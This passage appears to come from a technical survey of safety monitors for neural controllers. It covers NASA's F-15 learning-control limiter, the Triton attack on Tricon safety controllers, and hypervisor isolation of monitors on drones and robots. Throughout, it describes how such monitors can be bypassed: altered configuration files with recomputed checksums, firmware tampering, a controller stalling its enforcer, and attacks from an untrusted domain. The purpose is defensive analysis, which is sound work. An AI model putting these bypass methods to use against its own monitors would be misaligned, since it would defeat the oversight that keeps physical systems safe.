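| Left stabilator frozen | 8.5 g | about 2.5 g | 1.75 g | under 0.25 g |

In the canard case, the predicted load on the forward fuselage passed 200% of the design limit without the limiter and was well below 80% with it. These figures come from a computer model, and nobody would deliberately repeat the unprotected cases in flight. But when the team ran the simulator with the pilot's recorded stick movements from one flight, the simulated aircraft moved much as the real one had, which is some reason to trust the figures.

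### Choosing how tight to make the window

A network correcting for a frozen stabilator looks a lot like a network that has failed, because both suddenly produce a large command that persists in one direction. A window tight enough to stop every fault quickly would also stop the corrections the experiment was meant to test.

The team dealt with this by changing the drift rate during each test. Before any simulated damage, when the network had little to correct, the pitch window could drift by only one unit a second. For three seconds after the stabilator froze in place, the window could drift by 50 units a second, and after that by 90. The team used separate settings for different kinds and sizes of damage.

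This worked because the flight computers simulated the damage, so they already had its start time. On an aircraft with real damage, a system would first have to detect and classify it, or the designers would have to use a looser window all the time. The tests therefore do not show that the same limiter would be as effective in ordinary service.

In some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter still intervened too readily, disengaging the network within a few time steps. The engineers overcame this by replacing scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. The pilot also had to adapt to the monitor by pulling the stick back no faster than the window could drift. Burken and Larson report 14 occasions on which the floating limiter tripped the network. They do not separate real faults from false alarms, so we can learn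 little from this count about how well the team had tuned the limiter.

Limiting the network's authority could keep the aircraft from breaking up, but the network could still give poor commands that were too small or too smooth to trip the limiter. In flights with a frozen stabilator, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that learning generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections make the aircraft swing back and forth.

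### Simpler monitors and a loads monitor that did not fit

Napolitano and colleagues at West Virginia University, who helped NASA design the monitor, originally considered 36 signals. Half described errors in the aircraft's response, and half described the network's output, weights and weight changes. Their simulations suggested that none was redundant, because any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. They still cut the list to six, three response errors and three network outputs, because a simpler monitor would be easier to validate. They judged that careful tuning could make up for the slower detection, but with more false alarms.

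Their early limiter also calculated its bounds from the recent average and variability of each signal, so a network whose output gradually became more erratic would widen its own limits. The later version used constants chosen by the engineers, which the network's output could not change.

Burken and Larson describe a second monitor, which was meant to model structural loads at 40 locations on the aircraft and disengage the network if any location exceeded its design limit. Bomben and colleagues, who describe the model as predicting 45 loads at 20 stations, report that it needed more memory than the flight control processor had, so it did not run on board in the 2006 flights. The team used it before each flight to choose manoeuvres with a predicted worst-case load within 70% of the design limit, and ran it in the ground control room during the flight.

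Bomben and colleagues concluded afterwards that the model would not have been accurate enough to serve as an onboard monitor anyway. The team repeatedly adjusted the model's limits after comparing its predictions with flight measurements. This was easy on the ground, but on board each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight control software. A monitor that engineers are still calibrating may therefore be more useful outside the protected computer, provided that someone can act on its warnings in time.

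### Changing the limits without recompiling

The floating limiter's constants also needed tuning, so the engineers stored them in configuration files, separate from the compiled program. Burken and Larson describe the loading procedure. On the ground, engineers used a portable test computer to load the files and a checksum into the learning computer, which sent both over the data bus to the flight computers. A cockpit command sequence that worked only on the ground made the flight computers output the data again, presumably so the engineers could compare it with what they had loaded.

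The flight computers shared the checksum among all four channels. When the pilot first engaged the research mode, they recomputed the checksum from the file in memory and compared it with the shared value. If the two differed, the computers locked out the research mode and set a failure flag. The aircraft could still fly under conventional control, so a damaged file prevented the experiment without endangering the pilot.

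Larson and colleagues report that the team fixed some of the problems found in testing, including problems with the network's own settings, with a new configuration file rather than a new version of the program. Other problems would have required a new version, but the team judged them minor enough to work around and left them uncorrected.

The checksum catches accidental corruption, but not a wrong value that someone entered and saved properly. Suppose an engineer types 500 instead of 50 for the pitch drift rate in the earlier illustration. The new file's checksum is correct and matches across all four channels, so the research mode engages. The redundant computers don't catch the error because they all enforce the same wrong value. When the network fails, the window moves by 6.25 units in each step, and about 108 units, instead of 57.6, reach the aircraft before the monitor disengages the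 network.

An attacker could effectively remove the floating limiter without touching its code by setting the window's width to 300, which would let any command up to the range limit pass at once. As with the tank's settings, anyone able to change the file could also supply a matching checksum. The team's software tool for updating the network's configuration files recalculated their checksums automatically, as it had to for legitimate changes.

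The route the files took was also a weakness. The constants that restrained the learning computer, along with their reference checksum, passed through that computer on their way to the flight computers. An accidental fault there would probably have produced a mismatch, but malicious software could have altered both the constants and the checksum. This risk was reasonable for a research aircraft with a small team and a controlled hangar. A design that had to resist attack would need either a signature that the flight computers could check themselves or a separate route for the files.

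Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button actions, and the team tested and used only a small subset of about 450 possible configurations. To prevent mistakes in the cockpit, the control room cleared each selection in advance and confirmed it afterwards from the aircraft's instruments. These checks would catch a pilot selecting the wrong test, but not an error in the file that the test used.

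Repeating the simulated hard-overs with every new file would be a good way to find such a number, because a window that was too wide would show up as excessive acceleration. The compiled program could also contain limits that no configuration file could exceed, much like the hardwired maximum in Spiker's shutdown system. If the program capped the pitch drift rate at 100 units a second, it would reject the mistaken 500 and still let the engineers choose between 50 and 90. They would need a new version of the program only if the cap turned out to be wrong.

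## The Triton attack and the write lock left open

In 2017, attackers changed the code running in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a write lock, a key switch that can block the loading of new programs, but somebody had left it open on at least six of them. Although the controllers ran no neural network, they did the job of a safety monitor, and software could change the memory that held their instructions. Most monitor networks would store their weights in the same kind of memory.

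The controllers were Tricons, from the Triconex range of the French company Schneider Electric. They formed the plant's safety instrumented system, which is separate from the equipment that normally runs the process and shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. E&E News, drawing on interviews and unpublished documents, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) treats the company's identity as unconfirmed, though Hart Energy reports that the British government has placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia. At worst, the attack could have released toxic hydrogen sulfide or caused an explosion, according to Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who investigated it.

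### A shutdown that looked like a fault

On a Saturday in June 2017, a Tricon shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. At 7:43 pm on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems again took part of the complex offline. The engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens or on the plant floor.

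This time the investigators looked beyond the safety equipment. They noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and Gutmanis's team then found the malware now called Triton (also Trisis or HatMan). The attackers had entered through a badly configured firewall. E&E News reports that the plant stayed down for more than a week.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the malware's use to both June and August, so the June shutdown was probably a missed warning. It attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. The plant then went into a safe state. Jeffries and colleagues describe the trigger more specifically as a failed validation of the controller's code.

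The plant was safe partly because its controllers responded to an internal fault by shutting down, much as Spiker's system does when it loses power. It was also lucky that the attackers had made mistakes, because better-written malware might have stayed in the plant unnoticed. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes tests in which a version of the malware with the known bugs fixed let testers run code of their choice on a Tricon controller.

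### Purpose and authors

Disabling a safety controller does no harm while the process behaves normally. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an earlier version of the same US government report, points out that the danger comes from combining a disabled controller with an attack on the process itself. CISA thought it very likely that somebody had developed a second component for that purpose, but nobody had found one.

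The evidence about the attackers' aim is therefore indirect. In an assessment quoted by Security Affairs, Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the incident, had "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. *TRISIS Takeaways*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that analysed the malware, supports this view. Attackers who wanted only a shutdown could have caused one by much simpler means.

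In October 2018, Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, linked the attack with high confidence to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. One clue was that somebody had been reading public reports on Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence showing whether the institute wrote the malware. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on the institute, as Dark Reading reported.

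In March 2022, the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others installed Triton and, in 2018, tried unsuccessfully to hack a US company that owned similar refineries.

### What the key switch allows

Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* describes the positions of a Tricon's key. The last column below shows what each position would mean for the tank monitor if it ran on a Tricon and stored its 8-bar limit as a program variable.

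| Key position | What the controller accepts | What someone on the safety network could do to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run | No outside changes, unless the loaded program opens a window for them | Normally nothing |
| Remote | New values for variables, but no new programs | Raise it to 9 bar |
| Program | New values and new programs | Raise it, or load a program that ignores it |

A fourth position, Stop, halts the program and sets most outputs to zero. In a plant that follows the "de-energize to trip" principle, that would shut the process down.

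Maintenance staff need the key in Program to load a new or corrected safety program. ICS-CERT notes that many plants change often enough to need such loading fairly frequently, so they can rarely leave the key in Run permanently. Staff can also easily forget to turn the key back. A Tricon can accept changes while its safety program is running, so the plant may operate normally for months with the key in Program. Dragos describes, for comparison, Rockwell controllers that stop running their code in Program mode, which somebody would notice much sooner.

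The same position name can also mean different things on different controllers. On a Tricon, Remote blocks new programs, but on a Rockwell controller it can let engineers edit the program over the network while the machine is running. A technician who moves from one make to the other could leave the lock open, thinking it was closed.

### The stored copy stayed intact

A Tricon controller holds firmware from the manufacturer, which operates the controller, and a safety program from the plant's engineers, which contains the rules for shutting down their process. When the controller starts, it runs the firmware from a copy in working memory.

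According to ICS-CERT, nobody could alter the stored firmware, because it was in programmable read-only memory. The attackers instead changed the running copy. The write lock was open, so they could load their own program, which exploited a flaw in the firmware to modify that copy. They could then have changed the safety program, including its limits, at any time.

CISA also found that the malware altered a check that compared the working copy of the firmware with the stored copy. That check was part of the software under attack, which is an argument for checking running memory from somewhere the attacker cannot write to.

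A full reset of the controller removes the malware, because the firmware reloads from the intact copy. This makes recovery easier, but it can also erase evidence that investigators need. Dragos warns that the malicious code disappears when a controller loses power. That may help explain why Schneider's laboratory found so little in June, since the specialists presumably disconnected the controller to take it away.

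### Does turning the key to Run solve the problem?

Keeping the key in Run would probably have stopped this particular attack. Dragos concludes that the malware would have failed with the key in that position, and ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) confirms that it could install itself only with the key in Program. E&E News also reports that the attackers managed to overwrite only the controllers left in Program. Turning the key to Run takes almost no effort, so the advice to keep it there is sound, though limited.

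Turning the key to Run does not help after an infection, because the installed malware would obey commands in any key position. A plant that found all its keys in Program and turned them to Run would keep new attackers out, but the original attackers would still have access until somebody reset the controllers.

*TRISIS Takeaways* recommends setting the key switch to either Run or Remote, but Remote is the weaker choice for a monitor with adjustable limits, because it would have blocked Triton's new program but still let an intruder raise a pressure limit from 8 bar to 9. Dragos's own article on key switches warns that attackers can abuse Remote in this way.

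Dragos later found a more serious gap, which it describes in *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*. The Tricon's communication module, a separate card that connects the controller to the network, had two defects. One let an attacker disable the card, and the other let an attacker replace its software. An attacker could exploit both with the key in Run, because the key protects the main processors and the card runs its own code.

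According to Dragos, an attacker who controlled the card could use the defects to leave malware there and wait until an engineer next turned the key for legitimate work. The card could then pass the malware to the main processors and hide the change from the engineers' software and the operators' displays. No one has reported such an attack.

If the tank's engineers open the lock for a two-hour Program session every month, it is open for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time, instead of always. Keeping sessions this short greatly reduces the chance that an intruder who tries once will find the lock open, but an intruder already on the communication card can wait for the next session.

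Schneider fixed the firmware flaw in version 11.3, released in June 2018, and strengthened the controller's security further in version 11.4. The company also offered to examine controllers for the malware, but from February 2019 customers needed a support contract for this. The FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used the older, vulnerable versions.

The response to the communication-card defects was less satisfactory. Dragos found that Schneider had already fixed some problems without documenting them, which received public identifiers and an advisory only later. The owner of a safety controller has good reasons to put off an update, because it means opening the write lock and testing the system again. If the manufacturer doesn't mention that an update closes a security hole, the owner is likely to decide against it.

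### Locks in software and locks in wiring

Software in the Tricon evidently read the position of the physical key and used it to determine what to allow, since the altered firmware could change the controller's code in every key position. Turning the key does not seem to cut any connection to the memory. Attackers who control that software can make it ignore the key.

A stronger lock blocks writing in hardware. Many memory chips have a write-protect pin that prevents changes to their contents while it is held at the right voltage. If the designers of the tank monitor wire the key switch directly to this pin, no instruction from the processor can open the lock. They have to choose the chip carefully, because software can disable the pin on some models.

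Even a good physical lock protects only the chip it is wired to. The processor would normally copy the weights into faster working memory before using them, and an attacker could change that copy, as the Triton attackers did with the Tricon's firmware. The lock ensures that a restart restores the approved weights. The processor could instead read the weights directly from the locked chip, probably more slowly, but an attacker might still change the program that reads them.

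Engineers have to visit the plant to correct the monitor, as they would with a hardwired chip, but once there they only have to turn a key and load the new weights.

### Controlling the route to the controller

The attackers had to cross the office network and the plant's operational network before any key's position mattered. Jeffries and colleagues cite Mandiant's finding that the attackers were in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They also conclude that the plant had not properly separated its safety network from its other networks.

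Schneider and the US agencies recommend a separate safety network. Complete separation is difficult when other systems need the safety controllers' readings, for example to keep a history of the process. The FBI's solution is a unidirectional gateway, which passes data in one direction only. With a gateway on the tank's monitor, office staff could see the pressure but not send anything back to the monitor.

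The most sensitive machine on that network is the **engineering workstation**, the computer engineers use to load programs. The Tricons that Triton could infect did not require the workstation to prove its identity. They could accept connections only from certain network addresses, but that would not stop an attacker who had taken over the workstation or imitated its address. Later models accept signed programs, but CISA considers this only a stopgap because the signing certificates are on the workstation, where an attacker could use them. The official advice is therefore to keep the workstation secure, connect it only to the safety network, and scan any disc or USB drive before use. Engineers could also sign a monitor network's weights on a separate machine after testing, so that control of the workstation would not be enough to approve altered weights.

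An alarm can warn operators that somebody has left the lock open. The FBI recommends showing one on their screens whenever a key is in Program. Operators are well placed to judge such an alarm because they know when maintenance is due. Dragos shows how to build the alarm into the controller's program, but notes that an adversary might disable it there and suggests a second alarm that reports when the first stops running. A second contact on the key switch, wired directly to a lamp in the control room, would avoid relying on the controller.

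Dragos also recommends detecting program downloads on the network and saving a copy of each one to analyze later. On the tank, this would record every new set of weights, and engineers could compare it with the approved set. It would not reveal changes that an infected communication card made inside the controller. An intruder could also try to disguise the traffic, so detecting no downloads is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

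The FBI's list of measures includes managing changes of key position and regularly auditing the physical keys. It does not include **two-person authorisation**, but a plant could add it by giving one person the key and another the workstation's password. Neither could then load a program alone, and each might notice if the other forgot to close the lock. This would protect against one careless or malicious employee, but not against attackers who already controlled the workstation, because they could wait for two honest people to begin an approved job.

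The second person's consent also has to come through a channel that the attackers do not control. When Petro Rabigh's security team introduced login codes sent by text message, the attackers changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes. An approval sent through the office network would have the same weakness. Attackers in another country would find it much harder to impersonate someone standing at the cabinet with the key.

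### What would be different for a monitor network

Attackers could reach a monitor network's weights by the same routes, since a controller would store and load them like any other program data. This attack might be harder to notice. Triton was discovered because its faulty code produced an anomaly that the controllers could detect, but altered weights are still valid numbers, and a network that predicts 7.6 bar instead of 8.6 runs without triggering an error. Engineers also could not easily spot the change by reading the weights, just as they could not easily read the limits that Spiker spreads over many neurons.

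Freezing the network makes unauthorized changes easier to spot. Its weights should never change between approved updates, so any difference is suspicious, whereas many other values in a controller's memory, such as timers and sensor readings, change constantly in normal operation.

A network's owners can also limit how much depends on it. Jeffries and colleagues recommend additional protection that malware cannot easily reach, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays. A mechanical relief valve on the tank, set to open below 8.4 bar, would still work if the network's weights had been altered. It would be less useful against dangers that the network detects from a combination of readings, because a valve responds only to pressure.

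Official guidance is cautious about AI in this role. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, covers computers that control physical processes. It warns that attackers can manipulate AI models to bypass safety measures, and that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. It does not ban small monitor networks, and it mentions that some modern controllers run lightweight, pre-trained models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state.

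Several of its recommendations suit a locked monitor. The agencies want AI-enabled processes to have conventional automation or manual control to fall back on. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Because some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection, the agencies also advise owners to ask whether a product can work without one. A monitor on a separate safety network would have to work without one.

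The agencies' advice to update and validate AI models regularly is harder to reconcile with a write lock. They worry that a model will become less accurate as a plant's processes change, and a frozen monitor has that problem too. But each update to the tank monitor's weights requires another session with the key in Program, another connection from the workstation and another round of testing. Checking the network's accuracy every month and replacing the weights only when accuracy has clearly worsened would reduce the number of sessions, provided the engineers can make those checks with the key in Run.

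## Isolating the monitor on a shared computer

A petrochemical plant has room for safety controllers in their own cabinets, and NASA's F-15 could carry separate computers for learning and for flying, but a small drone or robot may have room for only one computer. A second adds weight, draws power and costs money. For such reasons, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes designs with several computers as unsuitable for some autonomous machines. The alternative is to run the controller and the monitor on one computer and separate them with a hypervisor.

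*Jiao* (2026), a paper on robot software, describes the programs that usually share such a computer. Motor control has to meet every deadline, perception can occasionally miss one, and the user interface has no timing guarantee. Conventional robot software runs all of them in shared memory, so a bug in the user interface could in principle overwrite a motor limit.

### How a hypervisor keeps programs apart

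A hypervisor runs underneath the operating systems and controls what each of them can reach. The processor uses tables to translate the addresses in a program into physical memory locations. Each operating system keeps these tables for its own programs, and the hypervisor separates their memory by adding a second set that the operating system cannot change. The second set for the tank's controller does not include the location of the 8-bar limit, so the processor blocks any attempt by the controller to overwrite it. This works even if an attacker has taken over the controller's whole operating system.

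The simplest way to divide processor time is to give the monitor and the controller separate cores. In static partitioning, as *Jiao* explains, the hypervisor assigns cores, memory and devices once, when it starts, so no later scheduling decision can take them away. In a control loop that ran about 1,000 times a second, isolation made cycle times much more regular. On a single core, the programs have to take turns, and the hypervisor needs a timer that the controller cannot reset.

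Isolation must cover devices, because a controller with direct access to the valve can ignore the monitor. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem on drones. A monitor called DATUM checks commands from the ground and can reject, for example, an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. But an attacker with full control of the drone's Linux system could send commands straight to the flight software, bypassing DATUM without altering it.

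Their solution uses seL4, a verified operating-system core, to put the network software in one partition and the monitor and flight software in another. The network software can only leave messages in a block of shared memory, and DATUM checks them before they reach the flight software. The team ran this design on an emulated computer rather than a flying drone.

### Checking the action and checking the time

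Complete isolation prevents untrusted software from affecting anything critical, so a neural network couldn't drive the car. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) proposes letting untrusted software control the machine as long as trusted code checks every command and supplies one when none arrives.

The controller runs in a virtual machine with a full operating system. A verified program called the logical enforcer runs beside it. The hypervisor protects the enforcer's memory, so the controller cannot alter it. If *s* is the state of the machine, *u* the proposed action and *A*(*s*) the set of actions the enforcer accepts in that state, the enforcer's output is

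> *u*, if *u* is in *A*(*s*); otherwise, any action from *A*(*s*).

Every action in *A*(*s*) must leave the machine in a recoverable state, meaning one from which it can still stay safe. For example, a car driving towards a wall must still have room to brake.

A second program, the temporal enforcer, is inside the hypervisor. Its output is

> the logical enforcer's action, if one has arrived by time *E*; otherwise, the backup action *u_b*.

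The framework needs a temporal enforcer as well as a logical one because the logical enforcer has nothing to check until the controller proposes something. A controller can therefore delay the logical enforcer indefinitely by withholding its proposal, without accessing the enforcer's memory. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, notes that memory protection guarantees a correct value, but potentially at the wrong time. The controller cannot delay the temporal enforcer, which needs no input from it.

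The temporal enforcer does not check the machine's state either, so its backup action must be safe in every recoverable state. Hovering usually meets this requirement for a drone, and shutting the feed and opening the vent meets it for the tank. Finding a single action that meets it is much harder for a car on a motorway, where an emergency stop can itself cause a crash.

### A correct command that comes too late

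In the framework's task model, each task repeats with a period *T* and must produce an output by a deadline *D*. It has an untrusted part, which runs in the virtual machine, and a trusted backup, which runs in the hypervisor. Engineers calculate *R*, the longest the backup could take to finish once its timer goes off. This includes waiting for other tasks' backups, because a backup runs to the end once it has started. The latest time at which the timer can go off is then

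> *E* = *D* − *R*.

The team's drone software sends a new velocity to the flight controller every 50 milliseconds, and the flight controller follows the last velocity it received. Suppose the deadline is also 50 milliseconds, the hover routine takes 2 milliseconds, and it may have to wait 3 milliseconds for another backup. *R* is then 5 milliseconds and *E* is 45.

In this hypothetical case, the drone is flying towards a virtual fence at 10 metres per second and needs 5 metres to stop. At time zero it is 5.7 metres from the fence. The controller stalls and proposes to keep going only after 130 milliseconds.

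| Time | Distance left without braking | Protected memory only | Protected memory and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5.7 m | Controller starts work | Controller starts work |
| 45 ms | 5.25 m | Logical enforcer is waiting | Timer goes off and the backup takes over |
| 50 ms | 5.2 m | Logical enforcer is still waiting | Hover command has gone out |
| 130 ms | 4.4 m | Logical enforcer rejects the proposal and sends "hover" | System discards the late proposal |
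| Outcome | | Drone crosses the fence by 0.6 m | Drone stops 0.2 m before the fence |

With protected memory only, the logical enforcer makes the right decision, but it makes it 80 milliseconds after the deadline.

The system has to discard the late proposal because the controller based it on an outdated position. A small program in the virtual machine's operating system does this, and the hypervisor also protects that program's memory.

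De Niz and colleagues designed the timer to be independent of the controller. The hypervisor and the virtual machine use separate hardware timers, and the virtual machine cannot reach the hypervisor's. The backups start from a list in the hypervisor's own storage, so they run even if the virtual machine never boots. Only the logical enforcer can cancel the timer, and it does so with the signal that carries the approved action. If that signal is missing for any reason, the backup acts, much as Spiker's shutdown system closes the valves when it loses power.

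The extended version of the paper includes a proof about an intruder who can change, delay, add or remove actions. De Niz and colleagues show that five conditions are necessary and sufficient to keep such an intruder from causing behaviour outside their model:

- Each task produces an output in every period.
- It produces only one.
- The output comes from one of the two enforcers.
- An output from the logical enforcer is based on readings taken in the same period.
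- The temporal enforcer starts at time *E* and finishes before the period ends.

The proof is about an abstract model, so it protects a real drone only if the software and hardware meet all five conditions.

### Crashing the operating system on purpose

The team built the framework on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with only one processor core active. In one experiment, they ran two tasks with periods of one and two seconds and deliberately crashed the virtual machine's operating system after about 4.1 seconds. Both controllers stopped permanently. The first task's backup ran at 5.15 seconds and then once a second, and the second task's backup at 8.06 seconds and again two seconds later.

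The one-second task had last finished normally at 3.32 seconds, so it produced nothing for 1.83 seconds, although it missed no deadline. A controller normally acts early in its period and a backup acts at the end, so two successive outputs can be almost two periods apart. In the fence example, an old velocity could stay in effect for nearly 100 milliseconds, so the logical enforcer's check has to allow for that delay.

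The team also connected the real mission and flight computers to a simulated drone, and reports that the enforcers prevented drone failures both when the controller ran late and when it failed completely. These tests are good evidence that the timer survives a crash, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker, because crashing the operating system does not test whether an attacker could break into the hypervisor.

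The slowest operation de Niz and colleagues measured, stopping a task that had used up its allotted time, took 26 microseconds on average and 43 at most. That is less than 0.1% of a 50-millisecond period, though the delay would matter more in a loop that ran thousands of times a second.

Unused processor capacity is a larger drawback. A controller that runs often may have to wait for the backups of all the other tasks, so engineers have to plan for that worst case. The team generated 100,000 random sets of tasks for each point on their graphs and tested whether every deadline was certain to be met. Some sets failed this test once the total load passed about 20% of the processor's capacity, and the failure rate rose quickly as the backups took up a larger share of the running time. This is a strong reason to make the backup as short as possible and to keep large networks out of the hypervisor.

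### Two virtual machines and a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues run the monitor in its own virtual machine. A hypervisor called CLARE separates this "safe" domain from a "rich" domain and lets the two exchange data through shared memory. The rich domain runs Linux and the neural controller, which the designers treat as untrustworthy. The safe domain runs the monitor and a conventional backup controller, reads the safety-critical sensors and drives the motors.

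| | Mixed-trust framework | Nesti and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the monitor | Logical enforcer in the controller's virtual machine, temporal enforcer in the hypervisor | Separate virtual machine |
| Processor | One core, used in turns | Separate cores for each domain |
| Response to a late controller | Fixed backup action | Backup controller that responds to the current state |
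| Software to trust | Hypervisor and a few small programs | Hypervisor, a second operating system, drivers, monitor and backup controller |

The first experiment used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller, a network with 769 weights and biases, balanced the rod upright by moving the arm. It ran in the rich domain, which had three processor cores, while the safe domain had one.

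Every two milliseconds, the monitor combined the two angles and their rates of change, *x*, into an instability index:

> *x*ᵀ*Px*

The table of constants *P* weights the four quantities so that the index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still. The monitor switches to the backup controller when the index reaches 1, which marks the edge of the region from which the designers expect the backup to recover. It does not switch back until the index falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh, so it can switch if Linux misses a deadline.

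When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

Unlike the switching rule for the tank, this monitor checks only where the pendulum is, not the command the network proposes. One bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state. They left this out because computing time was tight, their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. This is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but an attacker who controlled the network could search for such a command.

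Over 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange between the domains, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control loop had a period of 4 milliseconds, so the slowest exchange finished about 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. An exchange longer than any measured may be possible. Because the monitor checks for stale commands, a longer exchange would probably cause an unnecessary switch to the backup.

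### A rover and a simulated attack

The second experiment used a small four-wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor. The safe domain measured distances with a LiDAR, which scans the surroundings with laser light, and the network used those distances to choose the speed and direction. As obstacles came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

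The researchers commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle. Sending a small message from one domain to the other and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials, which is negligible compared with that cycle.

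Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack through the rich domain's internet connection, which doubled the network's commands, raising their maximum from 1 metre per second to 2. The rover swerved more and the monitor repeatedly limited its speed, but the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. They concede that this may not be a proper cyberattack. The doubled commands travelled through the normal channel, and nobody tried to break out of the rich domain. The test therefore supports the monitor's speed limits but provides little evidence about the hypervisor's isolation.

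The design also has a weak point. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the safety zones at the sides small to avoid constant stops. They justified this partly by the network's maximum speed of 1 metre per second, but an attacker in the rich domain can remove that limit, as the simulated attack did. The rover didn't hit the walls in that run, but a safety argument should not depend on a limit set inside an untrusted component.

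Three of the seven researchers disclose that they hold shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, and work for it or sit on its board. An independent attempt to cross from one domain to the other would be more convincing. A test closer to this took place in August 2021, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a drone protected by seL4. Gernot (2021), writing on the seL4 mailing list, reports that the hackers failed. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the seL4 project itself and does not describe what the hackers tried or how long they had.

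### What the isolation depends on

Isolation lets engineers stop worrying about faults in a large body of software, but only by trusting a smaller one.

**The hypervisor** comes first, since a flaw in it could expose everything it separates. Vasudevan, a member of the mixed-trust team, and colleagues have formally verified memory isolation in uberXMHF, the hypervisor that the team used, and other researchers have done the same for seL4. Nesti and colleagues describe no such proof for CLARE. A proof does not cover configuration mistakes, however. In the drone design by Amorim and colleagues, a file lists the memory regions that each partition can use, and seL4 provably blocks access to all others. If an engineer mistakenly lists the monitor's memory under the network software, seL4 will let that software access it.

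The hypervisor has to restrict **device access** as well as memory access, because many devices can write to memory without involving the processor. On the rover, only the safe domain could use the Ethernet port for the LiDAR and the USB port for the motors, while the rich domain used other ports for the camera and the internet. Nesti and colleagues found that dividing the devices complicated both the design and the testing.

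A perfectly isolated monitor can still make wrong decisions if its **sensor readings** are false. Having the monitor's side read the sensors directly, as on the rover, helps. In de Niz and colleagues' example program, the controller and the logical enforcer use the same reading of the state. If that reading passes through the untrusted operating system, an attacker there could presumably falsify it and get a dangerous command approved.

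**Shared hardware** can let domains affect each other in ways that the address tables do not control. Heavy memory use by one domain can slow another, so CLARE reserves memory bandwidth and divides the processor's cache to reduce this. An attacker may also be able to cause errors in neighbouring memory cells without writing to them.

A hypervisor protects nothing until it runs, so the order of **start-up** matters. The mixed-trust framework's hypervisor takes control first when the computer is switched on. Jailhouse, a hypervisor that *Jiao* describes, takes over only after Linux has started, so an attacker who already controlled Linux could probably alter Jailhouse before it began to enforce anything.

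Finally, **anyone who can replace the hypervisor** can remove the protection. A technician with the right password might do this through the update channel, and someone with physical access might swap the memory card. The hypervisor's stored copy therefore needs its own write lock or signature, just as the monitor's weights would without a hypervisor.

Some legitimate corrections require the same access. In the design with two virtual machines, engineers could replace the monitor without changing the hypervisor, provided the new monitor fitted the memory and cores they had set aside for it. In the mixed-trust framework, the backup action is part of the hypervisor, so changing that action means installing a new version of the most trusted software on the machine. Engineers can verify modules of uberXMHF separately, which should reduce the work.

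They would still have to repeat the timing analysis. If a corrected hover routine took 6 milliseconds instead of 2, *R* would rise from 5 to 9 and *E* would fall from 45 to 41. The controller would lose 4 milliseconds of working time in every cycle, and other tasks could also lose time waiting for the longer routine.

### Monitors that need a graphics processor

The monitors in these experiments were easy to isolate because they needed very little computation. Calculating the pendulum's instability index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. A network for the tank with about 2,000 weights would need about 2,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few microseconds. Engineers could write the network as a short program that needs no operating system and include it in the protected domain.

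A monitor that recognises pedestrians in camera images may need a much larger network and a graphics processor (GPU) to run it fast enough. Such networks usually need a framework like PyTorch or TensorFlow, along with Linux, device drivers and many outside libraries. Nesti and colleagues put this software in the untrusted domain because it is large, gives attackers many ways in and was not written to safety standards. Moving it into the monitor's domain would introduce the same weaknesses there.

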